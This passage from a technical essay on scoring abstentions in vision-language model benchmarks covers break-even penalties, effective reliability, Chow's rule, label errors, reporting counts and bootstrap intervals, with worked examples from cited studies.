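Gemini's 66% is only four points above the 62% for a model that never abstains. Gemini's precision of 78% is the highest in the table, but it is based on only 41 abstentions. With the instruction to abstain, Qwen-VL-Chat abstained on twice as many unanswerable questions, but it also abstained on 29% of answerable ones, up from 11%.

*PhantomBench* (2026) reports the same pattern for text questions. The three models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Many of the other models still separated the two kinds well, so high recall is a reason to check the over-abstention rate but doesn't show that it is high.

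Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, R the recall and O the over-abstention rate, then

precision = uR / (uR + (1 − u)O).

A model with 80% recall and 10% over-abstention has 89% precision when half of the questions are unanswerable and 47% when a tenth are. Precision figures from benchmarks with different mixes of answerable and unanswerable questions are therefore not comparable. Recall and over-abstention each describe one kind of question, so they stay the same when only the mix changes.

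### When the mix of questions decides the ranking

The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can by itself reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose an evaluator gives one point for a right answer to an answerable question and one for an abstention on an unanswerable question, and that Models P and Q behave as in the table above whatever the mix. The never-abstaining baseline is Model P with a guess in place of every abstention, which raises its accuracy on answerable questions from 80% to 82%.

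| Unanswerable questions in 1,000 | Model P (%) | Model Q (%) | Never abstain (%) | Always abstain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 10.0 |
| 250 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 25.0 |
| 500 | 55.0 | 75.0 | 41.0 | 50.0 |
| 900 | 35.0 | 87.0 | 8.2 | 90.0 |

Model P scores higher than Model Q when fewer than a quarter of the questions are unanswerable, and lower when more are. With 100 unanswerable questions, never abstaining scores higher than Model Q and within about a point of Model P, so the ability to abstain hardly raises a score on this mix. With 900, always abstaining scores higher than both models.

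Accuracy on answered questions also changes with the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Model P's accuracy falls from 78% with 100 unanswerable questions to 48% with 500, because it answers most of the unanswerable ones and gets them all wrong.

In MM-SAP's results, which model scores higher also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. Qwen-VL-Max answered 76.4% of the 750 answerable questions correctly, and GPT-4V answered 63.4% correctly. On the 400 unanswerable questions, GPT-4V abstained on 77.3% and Qwen-VL-Max on 70.3%. If each correct answer and each abstention on an unanswerable question earns one point, Qwen-VL-Max leads when less than 65% of the questions are unanswerable, as in MM-SAP (35%), and GPT-4V leads above that.

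An evaluator who knows how a model will be used can match the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions to that use. For 28.6% of the questions in the original VizWiz data, at least half of the annotators found no answer. With that share of unanswerable questions, Model Q would score slightly higher than Model P. For other uses, the right share may be unknown. If the evaluator publishes accuracy on answerable questions and abstention recall separately, readers can multiply each rate by the share of that kind of question they expect and add the results.

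## Choosing a score that charges for wrong answers

Separate rates let readers weigh them for themselves, but a leaderboard needs a single number to sort by. Any such number determines how sure a model must be before answering improves its score. If that threshold is low, developers who tune a model for the leaderboard have a reason to make it guess.

### The break-even chance

Suppose a model can answer a question or skip it, and its answer would have a chance p of being right. The *break-even chance* is the value of p at which answering and skipping give the same expected score.

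Under overall accuracy, answering raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. Under accuracy on answered questions, the chance of being right must exceed the model's current average, by the formula for one more answer given earlier. A model could get a perfect score on this second measure by correctly answering one easy question and skipping the rest.

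A fixed penalty sets the same break-even chance for every model. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention scores 0, the expected score of an answer is p − c(1 − p), which is positive when

p > c/(1 + c).

The penalty c is the number of right answers needed to offset one wrong answer. The break-even chance of being right is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3, 90% for 9 and 99% for 99.

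Some scores also give credit for abstaining. If an abstention earns b points, the break-even chance rises to (b + c)/(1 + c). In one I-CALM prompt, Zong and colleagues announced 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 1.4/2, or 70%. A penalty of 2.33 with no credit for abstaining would set the same threshold.

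The F-score used in several factuality tests is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy, C/N, and accuracy on answered questions, C/A. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so

F = 2/(N/C + A/C) = 2C/(N + A) = 2 × overall accuracy / (1 + answer rate).

Answering one more question changes the expected score to 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1), which is higher than before exactly when p > C/(N + A) = F/2. Since F cannot exceed 1, the break-even chance of being correct is never above 50%, and it is lowest for the lowest-scoring models.

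The ten answers ranked by confidence in an earlier section show how much the choice matters. Six of the ten were right.

| Score | Break-even chance | Number of answers that gives the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0 | 8, 9 or 10 (score 0.60) |
| F-score | F/2 | 8 (0.67) |
| Penalty of 1 | 50% | 6 or 8 (0.40) |
| Penalty of 3 | 75% | 3 (0.30) |
| Accuracy on answered questions | Current average | 1, 2 or 3 (1.00) |

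### The F-score in WorldVQA

In WorldVQA, Zhou and colleagues report an F-score for each model and describe it as the harmonic mean of the attempt rate and accuracy on answered questions, but their numbers follow the formula above. GPT-5.1 answered 83.7% of the questions and got 29.3% of those right. The harmonic mean of these two figures is 43.4%, but the published F-score is 26.7%, which equals 2 × 24.5/(1 + 0.837), where 24.5% is the model's overall accuracy.

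Zhou and colleagues intend the F-score to penalize both excessive refusal and excessive guessing, but it does little to discourage guessing. GPT-5.1's break-even chance is half its F-score of 26.7%, or about 13.4%, so it would raise its score by guessing on the questions it skipped if it got more than 13.4% of them right. A penalty of only 0.15 points per wrong answer would give the same break-even chance.

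### Effective reliability

Whitehead and colleagues adapted the fixed penalty to VQA v2's partial credit. Their *effective reliability* is the average over all questions of

- the answer's credit, if the model answers and earns any credit,
- −c, if the model answers and earns none,
- 0, if the model abstains.

An answer that matches only one annotator earns 0.3 points and avoids the penalty. Partial credit also raises the chance of a match needed to justify answering. If p is the chance of matching at least one annotator, m is the average score of answers that do, and c is the penalty, answering raises the expected score when p > c/(m + c). With a penalty of 1, this threshold is 77% for an answer that could earn only 0.3 points, compared with 50% for one that could earn full credit.

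If a model abstained on exactly the questions where its answer would earn nothing, its effective reliability would equal its ordinary accuracy, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. Each model's accuracy is therefore a fixed upper limit on its score. Partly for this reason, Whitehead and colleagues gave abstentions a score of zero, whereas an earlier measure gave them a negative score.

They scored the models at penalties of 1, 10 and 100. For each penalty, they chose the confidence threshold that scored best on one part of the data and then applied it to another. These are the results for CLIP-ViL, in points per 100 questions:

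| Penalty | Always answers | Softmax confidence | Trained selector | Perfect abstention | Selector's coverage (%) | Selector's risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.68 | 54.77 | 55.47 | 70.01 | 79.09 | 18.18 |
| 10 | −153.27 | 21.93 | 25.93 | 70.01 | 39.55 | 5.41 |
| 100 | −2162.82 | 2.82 | 8.00 | 70.01 | 11.37 | 0.60 |

CLIP-ViL's answers earned 70.01 points of credit per 100 questions, and about 22.3 of every 100 answers matched no annotator. Subtracting 1, 10 or 100 times 22.3 from 70.01 gives the three scores in the first column, apart from rounding.

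The selector scores only 0.7 points higher than softmax at a penalty of 1, but 5.2 points higher at a penalty of 100. With the larger penalty, the score depends on very few answers. The selector's answers earned about 11.3 points of credit per 100 questions and lost 3.3 in penalties. That loss corresponds to roughly 35 answers with no credit among 106,000 questions. The selector's lead is still clear, because the standard deviation over ten training runs was below 0.8 points for both methods.

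### When never answering comes first

In *Lost in Contrast* (October 2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues used effective reliability to compare ways of generating answers. They studied contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's predictions by comparing them with its predictions for a distorted or missing image. The adjustment turned many justified abstentions into wrong answers, so they designed a version that preserves the effect of an instruction to abstain. They tested nine open models on 2,424 photographs of dishes from Food-101 and 512 VizWiz questions.

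When every answer is simply right or wrong, as on Food-101, they show that

effective reliability = coverage × [1 − (1 + c) × risk].

The score is negative whenever risk exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 50% at a penalty of 1, 9.1% at 10 and 1.0% at 100. At penalties of 10 and 100, every method scored below zero with every model on both tests. A system that abstained on every question would have scored exactly zero and come first. (Its risk would be undefined, because it would have no answers.)

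When a score stays below zero, an increase is also weak evidence that a model has become better at choosing what to answer. On VizWiz with a penalty of 1, one of the new methods raised InternVL3.5's score from −45.1 to −38.3, while its coverage fell from 97.3% to 76.4%. Discarding the original method's answers at random until coverage matched would have raised the score further, to about −35.4. The new method's risk was 1.8 percentage points higher than the original's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that effective reliability can improve without a fall in risk.

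Zhang and colleagues rank methods mainly by *decision utility*, which gives one point for a right answer or a justified abstention and zero otherwise. On Food-101, they count an abstention as justified if the model did not rank the correct dish first and failed to name it in ten separate attempts. InternVL3.5 met both conditions on 1,075 of the 2,424 photographs, so abstaining on every photograph would score 44.3%. The two new methods scored 29.1% and 29.4%.

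Decision utility has no fixed break-even chance, because it depends on how likely an abstention is to be justified. It can also rank methods differently from effective reliability. For LLaVA-Mistral on VizWiz, the two new methods were almost level on decision utility (40.3% and 40.0%), but their effective reliability at a penalty of 1 was −20.1 and −9.0. The second method answered 31.8% of the questions, compared with 52.2% for the first, and so gave fewer wrong answers.

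An evaluator can guard against these surprises by adding to every ranking a system that never answers, which scores 0. In the main WorldVQA results, such a system would beat every model at a penalty of 1. Even Gemini-3-pro was right on 47.4% of the questions and wrong on 52.0%, for a score of −4.6. The scores are this low partly because WorldVQA removed easy questions, so a negative score on it does not mean that the model would do more harm than good on the questions people usually ask.

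### The penalty at which two models tie

In the earlier SimpleVQA comparison, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO (920 right, 985 wrong) and Doubao-vision-pro-128k (804 right, 800 wrong) tie when

920 − 985c = 804 − 800c,

which gives c = 116/185, or about 0.63.

| Score, per 100 questions | InternVL | Doubao |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (penalty of 0) | 45.4 | 39.7 |
| F-score | 46.8 | 44.3 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 21.1 | 20.0 |
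| Penalty of 1 | −3.2 | 0.2 |
| Penalty of 3 | −100.5 | −78.8 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 48.3 | 50.1 |

InternVL gave 301 more answers and got 116 more right, or 38.5% of the extra answers. The models tie at a penalty of 0.63 because extra answers break even at that penalty when 38.5% of them are right. InternVL's extra answers therefore raise its score at smaller penalties and lower it at larger ones. The F-score favours InternVL because, for these models, extra answers need to be right only about 23% of the time to break even.

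Doubao's 3.4-point lead at a penalty of 1 is uncertain, because two equally good models would typically differ by up to about 2.9 points by chance on a test of this size. Publishing the tie point is still more useful than publishing scores at one penalty, because readers can compare it with the penalty that suits their use.

### Chow's rule and stated targets

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the general rule long before language models existed. Whitehead and colleagues trace the option to reject an uncertain input to Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition and a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Under Chow's rule, a system answers only if the probability of its most likely answer is at least

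(cost of an error − cost of abstaining) / (cost of an error − cost of a right answer).

Points earned count as negative costs. If the costs are c for a wrong answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a correct answer, the rule gives a confidence threshold of c/(1 + c) for answering. If abstaining earns b points, the threshold is (b + c)/(1 + c).

Chow's rule can be applied once someone has set the penalties, but most tests of language models don't state any. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) surveys ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine mark responses only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Abstaining can then never be the best choice, however low the model's confidence in its answer. The paper argues that adding a few specialised tests of false statements would not change this, because developers would still be competing on the main benchmarks.

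Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding a confidence target t to the prompts of existing benchmarks. The prompt would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and explain that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points while an abstention scores zero. This penalty is the break-even formula solved for the penalty. They suggest targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They give the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds. With a target of 0, wrong answers lose no points, as in ordinary marking.

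They cite exams as a precedent. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know this in advance from the instructions.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies too much between questions and users for a benchmark to capture. They argue that telling models the penalty makes the marking fair even if the number is picked at random. A model that is told the penalty can adjust to it, so one model could be the best at every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers less often will do best at some penalties and one that answers more often will do best at others.

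This reply is convincing about fairness, but an evaluator still has to choose which result to put first. Reporting only overall accuracy amounts to choosing a penalty of zero, which suits few people who have to act on the answers. Someone who would accept one wrong answer for every four right ones should use a penalty of 4. If the users are unknown, an evaluator can report scores at several penalties, along with the penalties at which the leading models tie.

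Stated targets also test whether a model can estimate how likely its answers are to be right. If Gemini-3-pro followed a target of 0.9 using the confidences it gave in WorldVQA, it would give every answer it rated at 95% or more. Probably no more than 56% of those were right, so it would lose an average of at least 3.4 points on each. An evaluator with access to confidence scores can separate this ability from the rest of the score by choosing the best threshold for each penalty on other data, as Whitehead and colleagues did.

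*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026) describes a direct way to test this on text questions. The prompt states the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and only the penalty changes between runs. The model also states its confidence. If it reports 80%, it should answer at a penalty of 1 and abstain at a penalty of 9. A model that answers in both cases either ignores the penalty or doesn't act on its stated confidence.

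### CRAG-MM and FACTS Multimodal

Two large multimodal benchmarks from 2025 take opposite approaches to wrong answers. Meta's *CRAG-MM* (2025) tests systems that can look up information to answer questions about images, asked either one at a time or in conversations. *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes a system built for the benchmark, reports that a fully correct answer scores 1, a missing answer 0 and an incorrect answer −1. The average, called "truthfulness", determines the ranking. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, and the break-even chance of being correct is 50%.

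GPT-5 Mini, the best model without retrieval, had 37% accuracy and 18% truthfulness on single questions. Truthfulness here is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model got 19% of the questions wrong and left 44% unanswered. It therefore answered about 56% of the questions and got about 66% of those right. Simple retrieval systems raised the best truthfulness score to 32%.

In conversations, two wrong answers in a row end the exchange, and all later questions count as missing. After one error, another wrong answer would therefore lose the model its future points as well as incur the penalty. Suppose three questions remain after the current one, each worth an expected 0.3 points. A right answer now brings 1 + 0.9 points, an abstention 0.9 and a wrong answer −1. The break-even chance of being right rises from 50% to 1.9/2.9, or 66%. If the model's expected score on the remaining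 questions is negative, the effect reverses, because ending the conversation early avoids those losses.

The text-only predecessor, *CRAG* (2024), also gives half a point to useful answers with minor errors. It scores empty outputs and requests for clarification as missing, the same as "I don't know". This avoids treating a technical failure as a false statement, but the score alone doesn't show how many missing answers were deliberate.

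Google's FACTS Multimodal does not deduct marks for wrong answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of about 1,500 questions, each with a list of facts written by people, some of them marked essential. An AI judge counts a response as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, common knowledge or the image. "Coverage" here refers to the facts included in a response, not to how often the model answers.

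An abstention covers no essential facts, so it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. The break-even chance for attempting a question is therefore zero. But once a response covers the essential facts, adding more detail can only lower its expected score. One response to a picture of a mural covered all four essential facts but scored zero because it described the artist's black signature as white.

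| Model | Covers essential facts (%) | Contains a contradiction (%) | Accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4 | 42.7 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5 | 59.9 | 35.3 | 44.1 |
| Grok 4 | 57.8 | 68.0 | 25.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks above GPT-5 on accuracy by less than the margin of error, but 42.7% of its responses contained a contradiction, compared with 35.3% for GPT-5. If each response with a contradiction lost points, GPT-5 would overtake Gemini 3 Pro at a penalty of about 0.27 points. GPT-5's lower contradiction rate could come partly from abstentions, which contain nothing to contradict.

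The judge may not be accurate enough to support such a penalty. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with only 63.4% of the contradictions it reported, so more than a third of the penalties could fall on responses that people would have accepted.

### Label errors at high penalties

Wrong reference answers cause the same problem, and it grows with the penalty. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but a share e of the references are wrong and mark it down. Its score is (1 − e) − ce, which reaches zero when

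c = (1 − e)/e.

If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a penalty of 99 would leave a perfect model scoring no better than one that never answered. If 5% are wrong, a penalty of 19 would do the same. He and Chen judged 7 of 100 annotations in VAD-R to be faulty, and if all such faults affected the marking, the limit would be about 13. A penalty of 100 therefore requires unusually accurate labels.

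To test this objection, Whitehead and colleagues used the hand check described earlier to recalculate the scores at a penalty of 100, leaving out the penalties they judged unfair. In the run they checked, CLIP-ViL's score rose from 8.74 to 9.31 with the selector and from 1.32 to 1.69 with softmax confidence. The results were almost the same whether they counted the unfairly penalized answers as correct or as abstentions, because removing a penalty of 100 changes the score far more than adding a credit of 1. The ranking of the confidence methods stayed the same for all four models.

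Label errors affected the selectors more than they did softmax confidence. For CLIP-ViL, about 87% of the selector's penalized answers were actually wrong, compared with 95% for softmax. The percentages and score changes imply that the selector was penalized for 47 answers, 6 of them unfairly, so the original scores slightly understated the selector's advantage over softmax.

The check answers the objection for these models on VQA v2, but its result may not hold for other tests. VQA v2 penalizes an answer only if none of ten annotators wrote it, which protects against a single careless label, but many newer benchmarks have only one reference answer per question. The 2022 models also made many real errors, and as models improve, faulty labels will account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Whitehead and colleagues checked only the penalized answers, so they could not have found wrong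 answers that earned credit because an annotator had made the same mistake.

When a strict threshold leaves only a few dozen penalized answers, an evaluator can still check them by hand. If there are too many to check, the evaluator can estimate e from a sample and set the penalty well below (1 − e)/e, which limits the influence of label errors.

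## Reporting answer rates, abstentions and accuracy together

The counts behind a score let readers calculate any of the rates described so far, apply a different penalty for wrong answers, or treat technical failures differently, which they can't do with the score alone. The counts take up a few lines in a table, so evaluators have little reason to leave them out.

### A minimum report on two models

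Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 1,000 questions, four about each of 250 images. Of the questions, 800 are answerable and 200 are not. The report starts with the counts and groups abstentions by the reason the model gave.

| Outcome | Model X: answerable | Model X: unanswerable | Model Y: answerable | Model Y: unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 560 | – | 500 | – |
| Wrong answer | 160 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
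| Abstained: missing evidence | 20 | 60 | 60 | 130 |
| Abstained: lack of knowledge | 30 | 5 | 80 | 10 |
| Abstained: policy | 10 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained: no reason given | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Technical failure | 10 | 2 | 30 | 5 |

The rates follow from the counts.

| Rate | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 840/1,000 = 84.0% | 620/1,000 = 62.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 560/840 = 66.7% | 500/620 = 80.6% |
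| Overall accuracy | 560/1,000 = 56.0% | 500/1,000 = 50.0% |
| Over-abstention rate | 70/800 = 8.8% | 190/800 = 23.8% |
| Abstention recall | 78/200 = 39.0% | 155/200 = 77.5% |

The last part describes the method.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Answer the question about the image. If you can't answer it, say so." (before each question) |
| Labelling | A language model labelled every response; two people checked 200 random responses and every technical failure |
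| Retries | Up to two after a technical failure, none after an abstention |
| Output limit | 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), including reasoning |
| Second operating point | A request for a best guess wherever a model had abstained on an answerable question |

In this second round, Model X made 60 guesses and got 21 right, while Model Y made 150 and got 75 right. Both still declined the questions they had refused on policy grounds. On the answerable questions, Model X's answer rate rose from 90.0% to 97.5% and its accuracy on answered questions fell from 77.8% to 74.5%. Model Y's answer rate rose from 72.5% to 91.3%, and its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 78.8%.

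Model X gives 60 more right answers and 160 more wrong ones than Model Y, so it is the better choice only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than 0.375 times the benefit of a right one. Model Y abstains about twice as often on unanswerable questions, but also nearly three times as often on answerable ones. With the guesses included, the two models get almost the same number of answerable questions right (581 and 575), so Model X's lead in overall accuracy comes mostly from Model Y abstaining more often. Technical failures don't explain the lead, because Model Y would still be behind if all 30 of its failures on answerable questions had been right answers.

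The report doesn't show that Model Y would be right 80.6% of the time on all 1,000 questions, or that either model would behave the same way under another instruction.

Suresh and colleagues publish counts of this kind for every model and instruction in their study of refusals. With no instruction, for example, InternVL3-2B's 900 responses consisted of 775 attempted answers, 77 evidence-based refusals and 48 generic ones. The researchers also flagged 16 of the 900 as mixed.

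Results for unanswerable questions need their own column because an answer given without evidence can still match the reference. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a patient had pneumonia. In one test, they replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "No" to every question about a finding, which matched the label for every patient who didn't have it. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599 times, usually pointing out that the picture showed no chest. Scoring both models against the original labels would have credited Qwen's matching answers and given Gemma no credit for its refusals.

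### Excluding non-answers or counting them as wrong

Published tests handle non-answers differently, and the choice can change a score by many points. *HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) contains 12,976 five-option questions about 500 first-person videos of everyday activities. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 37.3%, but according to a footnote, this score covers only 445 of the videos and 10,842 of the questions. An appendix lists the model's refusal rate as 16.45%, with content filters and privacy concerns among the suggested causes. The other systems listed there refused less than 0.4% of the questions.

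Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower Gemini's score from 37.3% to 31.2%. Its lead over GPT-4, which worked from written descriptions of the videos, would shrink from 11.6 points to about 5.5. Gemini would still come first. Readers can check this only because the researchers published the number of questions it answered. The abstract reports the 37.3% without mentioning refusals.

Lotfinia and colleagues excluded non-answers from their main rates, reported them separately, and then recalculated accuracy with every non-answer counted as wrong. This choice affected MedGemma-27B-text most, a medical model that they ran without images to measure how well it could do from the questions alone. For 251 of the 2,548 questions, it sensibly output a request for the image instead of an answer. Its accuracy was 55.3% with these questions excluded and 49.8% with them counted as wrong. Answering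 "No" to every question scored 52.0%, so the model appears to beat this baseline only when non-answers are excluded.

The table lists these cases and one from Han and colleagues, who counted all refusals and failures as wrong in their test on laboratory data. The second HourVideo score and the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from published counts.

| System and test | Answer rate (%) | Accuracy, non-answers excluded (%) | Accuracy, non-answers wrong (%) |
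|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, chest X-rays | 93.9 | 40.7 | 38.2 |
| MedGemma-27B-text, chest X-rays | 90.1 | 55.3 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, HourVideo | 83.6 | 37.3 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, laboratory data | 55.2 | 55.5 | 30.6 |

When non-answers are excluded, accuracy describes only the questions a model answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 37.3% of the video questions it answered. Counting non-answers as wrong gives its accuracy on the whole test, which was 31.2%. Neither figure alone shows how often the model gave a wrong answer, but together they imply that it did so on 52.4% of all the questions.

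Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 30.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. They mark models that refused questions with an asterisk, which doesn't indicate how many were refused, but their error analysis lists 274 wrong responses with text and 500 empty refusals for Claude. If that analysis covers all 1,116 questions, Claude got 342 right, or 55.5% of those it answered. This is slightly higher than the 54.9% that put Gemini 4 Argon first on the full test. It doesn't show that Claude is more capable, because the questions it refused may have been harder than the rest. But a reader who saw only the 30.6% would probably assume that Claude had misread the data on most questions, when almost two thirds of its failures were refusals.

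An evaluator can also exclude a whole category, as Zhou and colleagues did with WorldVQA's 500 questions about notable people. They argue that refusals based on privacy and safety rules don't necessarily reflect a lack of knowledge, so all ten closed models have a dash instead of a score in that category. Excluding the category is reasonable for a test of what models can recognise, and many people would want a model to refuse some of these questions anyway.

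The exclusion also removes those refusals from the published answer rates, and it could affect the ranking. If Gemini-3-pro refused all 500 questions, its accuracy on the full set of 3,500 would be 47.4% × 3,000/3,500, or 40.6%. Kimi K2.5, an open model, had an F-score of 50.9% on the category, which would put its accuracy on the full set at about 47%. Including the category would then turn Gemini's 1.1-point lead into a deficit of about six points. Zhou and colleagues could have kept their main ranking and added each model's refusal count for the category to show how much the exclusion matters.

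### Output limits, prompts and settings

Some non-answers come from the evaluator's own settings. In the chest X-ray study, this most affected DeepSeek-R1-7B, a text-only model that reasons in writing before it answers, which the researchers used as a second control without images. With an output limit of 2,048 tokens, it answered 2,392 of the 2,548 questions. It abstained on four and gave no final answer on 152, almost always because it had reached the limit.

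Lotfinia and colleagues reran the truncated outputs with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The answered share rose from 93.9% to 99.8%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from 40.7% to 41.5%. These figures imply that about 54% of the recovered answers were right, compared with 41% of the earlier ones. The model therefore did no worse on the truncated questions than on the others, and counting them as wrong understated its accuracy.

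A more permissive script that accepted the first "Yes" or "No" anywhere in an output raised the answered share to 100% without any reruns. Only about 39% of the added answers were right, because the script was picking words out of unfinished reasoning. Rerunning is slower, but it measures what the model would have answered.

Small changes to the prompt had even larger effects. The standard prompt asked whether a finding was present in the X-ray and ended "Answer with a single word: Yes or No." A shorter version asked only whether the finding was present, followed by "Yes or No." With the shorter prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered all 452 questions, but Mistral-Small-4 answered only 0.2% of them because its explanations ran past the 128-token limit. LLaVA-Med-7B's answer rate was 1.5%, and even those answers were false matches, because the script had counted the "No" in sentences such as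 "The chest No. is a reference number". An answer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt and output limit.

Accuracy can also depend on whether questions are sent in batches or one at a time. Chandrasegaran and colleagues sent HourVideo questions in batches to save money. On a sample of 570 questions, sending them one at a time lowered Gemini's accuracy from 38.9% to 36.8% and tripled the cost. They therefore require anyone submitting results to state which method they used.

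Evaluators have to record these details during the test because they may be impossible to recover later. Han and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at the "xhigh" reasoning setting but say they can't confirm it. The results file behind its score has 461 right answers and is identical to a file whose name suggests that no reasoning setting was chosen. Another file has 477 right answers. Han and colleagues also couldn't fully recover the output limits or dates for some other runs. Saving the complete request with each response would have settled these questions.

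### Confidence intervals when questions share an image

Model X's overall accuracy would probably differ slightly from 56.0% on another 1,000 questions of the same kind. If every question were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.1 points either side. But the invented test has four questions per image, and one blurred photograph can spoil all four. If m questions share each image and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9 and the interval widens to about 4.2 points either side.

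The number of answers is random, which adds further uncertainty to accuracy on answered questions. On another set of questions, Model Y might answer 590 or 650 instead of 620, and those it answered might be easier or harder. A formula that treats 620 as fixed does not account for this variation.

The paired bootstrap described earlier handles both problems if it draws images instead of single questions. For the invented test, each round would draw 250 images from the original 250, allowing repeats, and include all four questions about an image each time that image was drawn.

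The number of answered questions, which is the denominator of this accuracy, can change from draw to draw. Suppose a model answers four questions about the first of three images and gets all four right, answers two about the second and gets one right, and answers one about the third and gets it wrong. Its accuracy on answered questions is 5/7, or 71%. A draw that contains the first image twice and the third once gives 8/9, or 89%. A draw that contains the second image once and the third twice gives 1/4, or 25%. With 250 images, the results vary much less.

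Suresh and colleagues used this method for their 900 questions, which cover only 176 images. Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients instead, since one patient can have several X-rays. In general, the evaluator should resample the largest unit that questions share, which in HourVideo would be the video. Gemini's missing answers were probably concentrated in certain videos, because the 55 videos left out would account for about two thirds of them at the average of 26 questions per video.

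Pairing also narrows the interval for the difference between the models. Suppose only Model X is right on 150 questions and only Model Y is right on 90, which gives the 6-point gap in overall accuracy. The standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points, ignoring that some questions share an image. It would be 2.2 points if the models had answered separate sets of questions. Pairing helps because the 410 questions that both got right, and the 350 that neither did, contribute nothing to the gap.

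Scoring two models only on the questions that both answered, as suggested earlier, can change the gap between their scores. When Lotfinia and colleagues scored each model on all the questions it answered, MedGemma-27B-text scored 7.4 points higher than LLaVA-Med-7B. On the questions that both answered, it scored only 4.6 points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 6.3). LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" to every question, and the questions that MedGemma declined came from a group in which the right answer was usually "No". Those questions had therefore lowered LLaVA-Med's score but not MedGemma's.

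These intervals account only for the choice of questions and images, not for labelling errors or the effect of changing the prompt. In the chest X-ray study, changing the prompt had an effect far larger than any of the intervals.

### Results by category and by group of people

An average doesn't show whether refusals are concentrated in one subject. Han and colleagues link the Claude models' refusals to biochemistry questions about viruses and pathogens. But only 344 of their questions are labeled biochemistry, so at least 156 of Claude Opus 5.5's 500 refusals must have been on other questions. With a count of refusals for each subject, a materials scientist could see whether the problem affects their field.

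The same applies to groups of people, and abstention can widen the differences between them. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained image and text classifiers on five datasets with misleading clues, then withheld the least confident predictions. One task was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and detecting these cases matters most because they may still be undiagnosed.

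Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy benefited much less. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the classifiers identified hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. Results for the worst group were mixed on the chest X-rays and the other two datasets.

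Accuracy can fall in this way when a model assigns higher confidence to its wrong answers about a group than to its right ones. Suppose a model answers every question and gets 810 of 900 right about a large group and 50 of 100 right about a small group, for an overall accuracy of 86%. A confidence threshold then leaves 720 answers about the large group, 698 of them right, and 40 about the small group, 12 of them right. Accuracy on answered questions rises to 710/760, or 93%, but in the small group it falls from 50% to 30%. The answer rate is also lower for the small group, at 40% compared with 80% for the large group.

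Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across the groups at random. The real classifiers did much worse than the hypothetical ones on the least accurate group, so abstention favoured groups that already had high accuracy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires group labels, which developers often lack.

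The researchers chose datasets with known misleading clues, and their classifiers abstained when confidence fell below a threshold instead of declining in words. The gaps may be smaller or larger in current multimodal models. But the same thing can happen in any model whose confident errors are concentrated in one group, and an evaluator can check for it by reporting the answer rate and the accuracy on answered questions for each group. Accuracy alone would not show whether a model serves one group worse by declining more of its questions.

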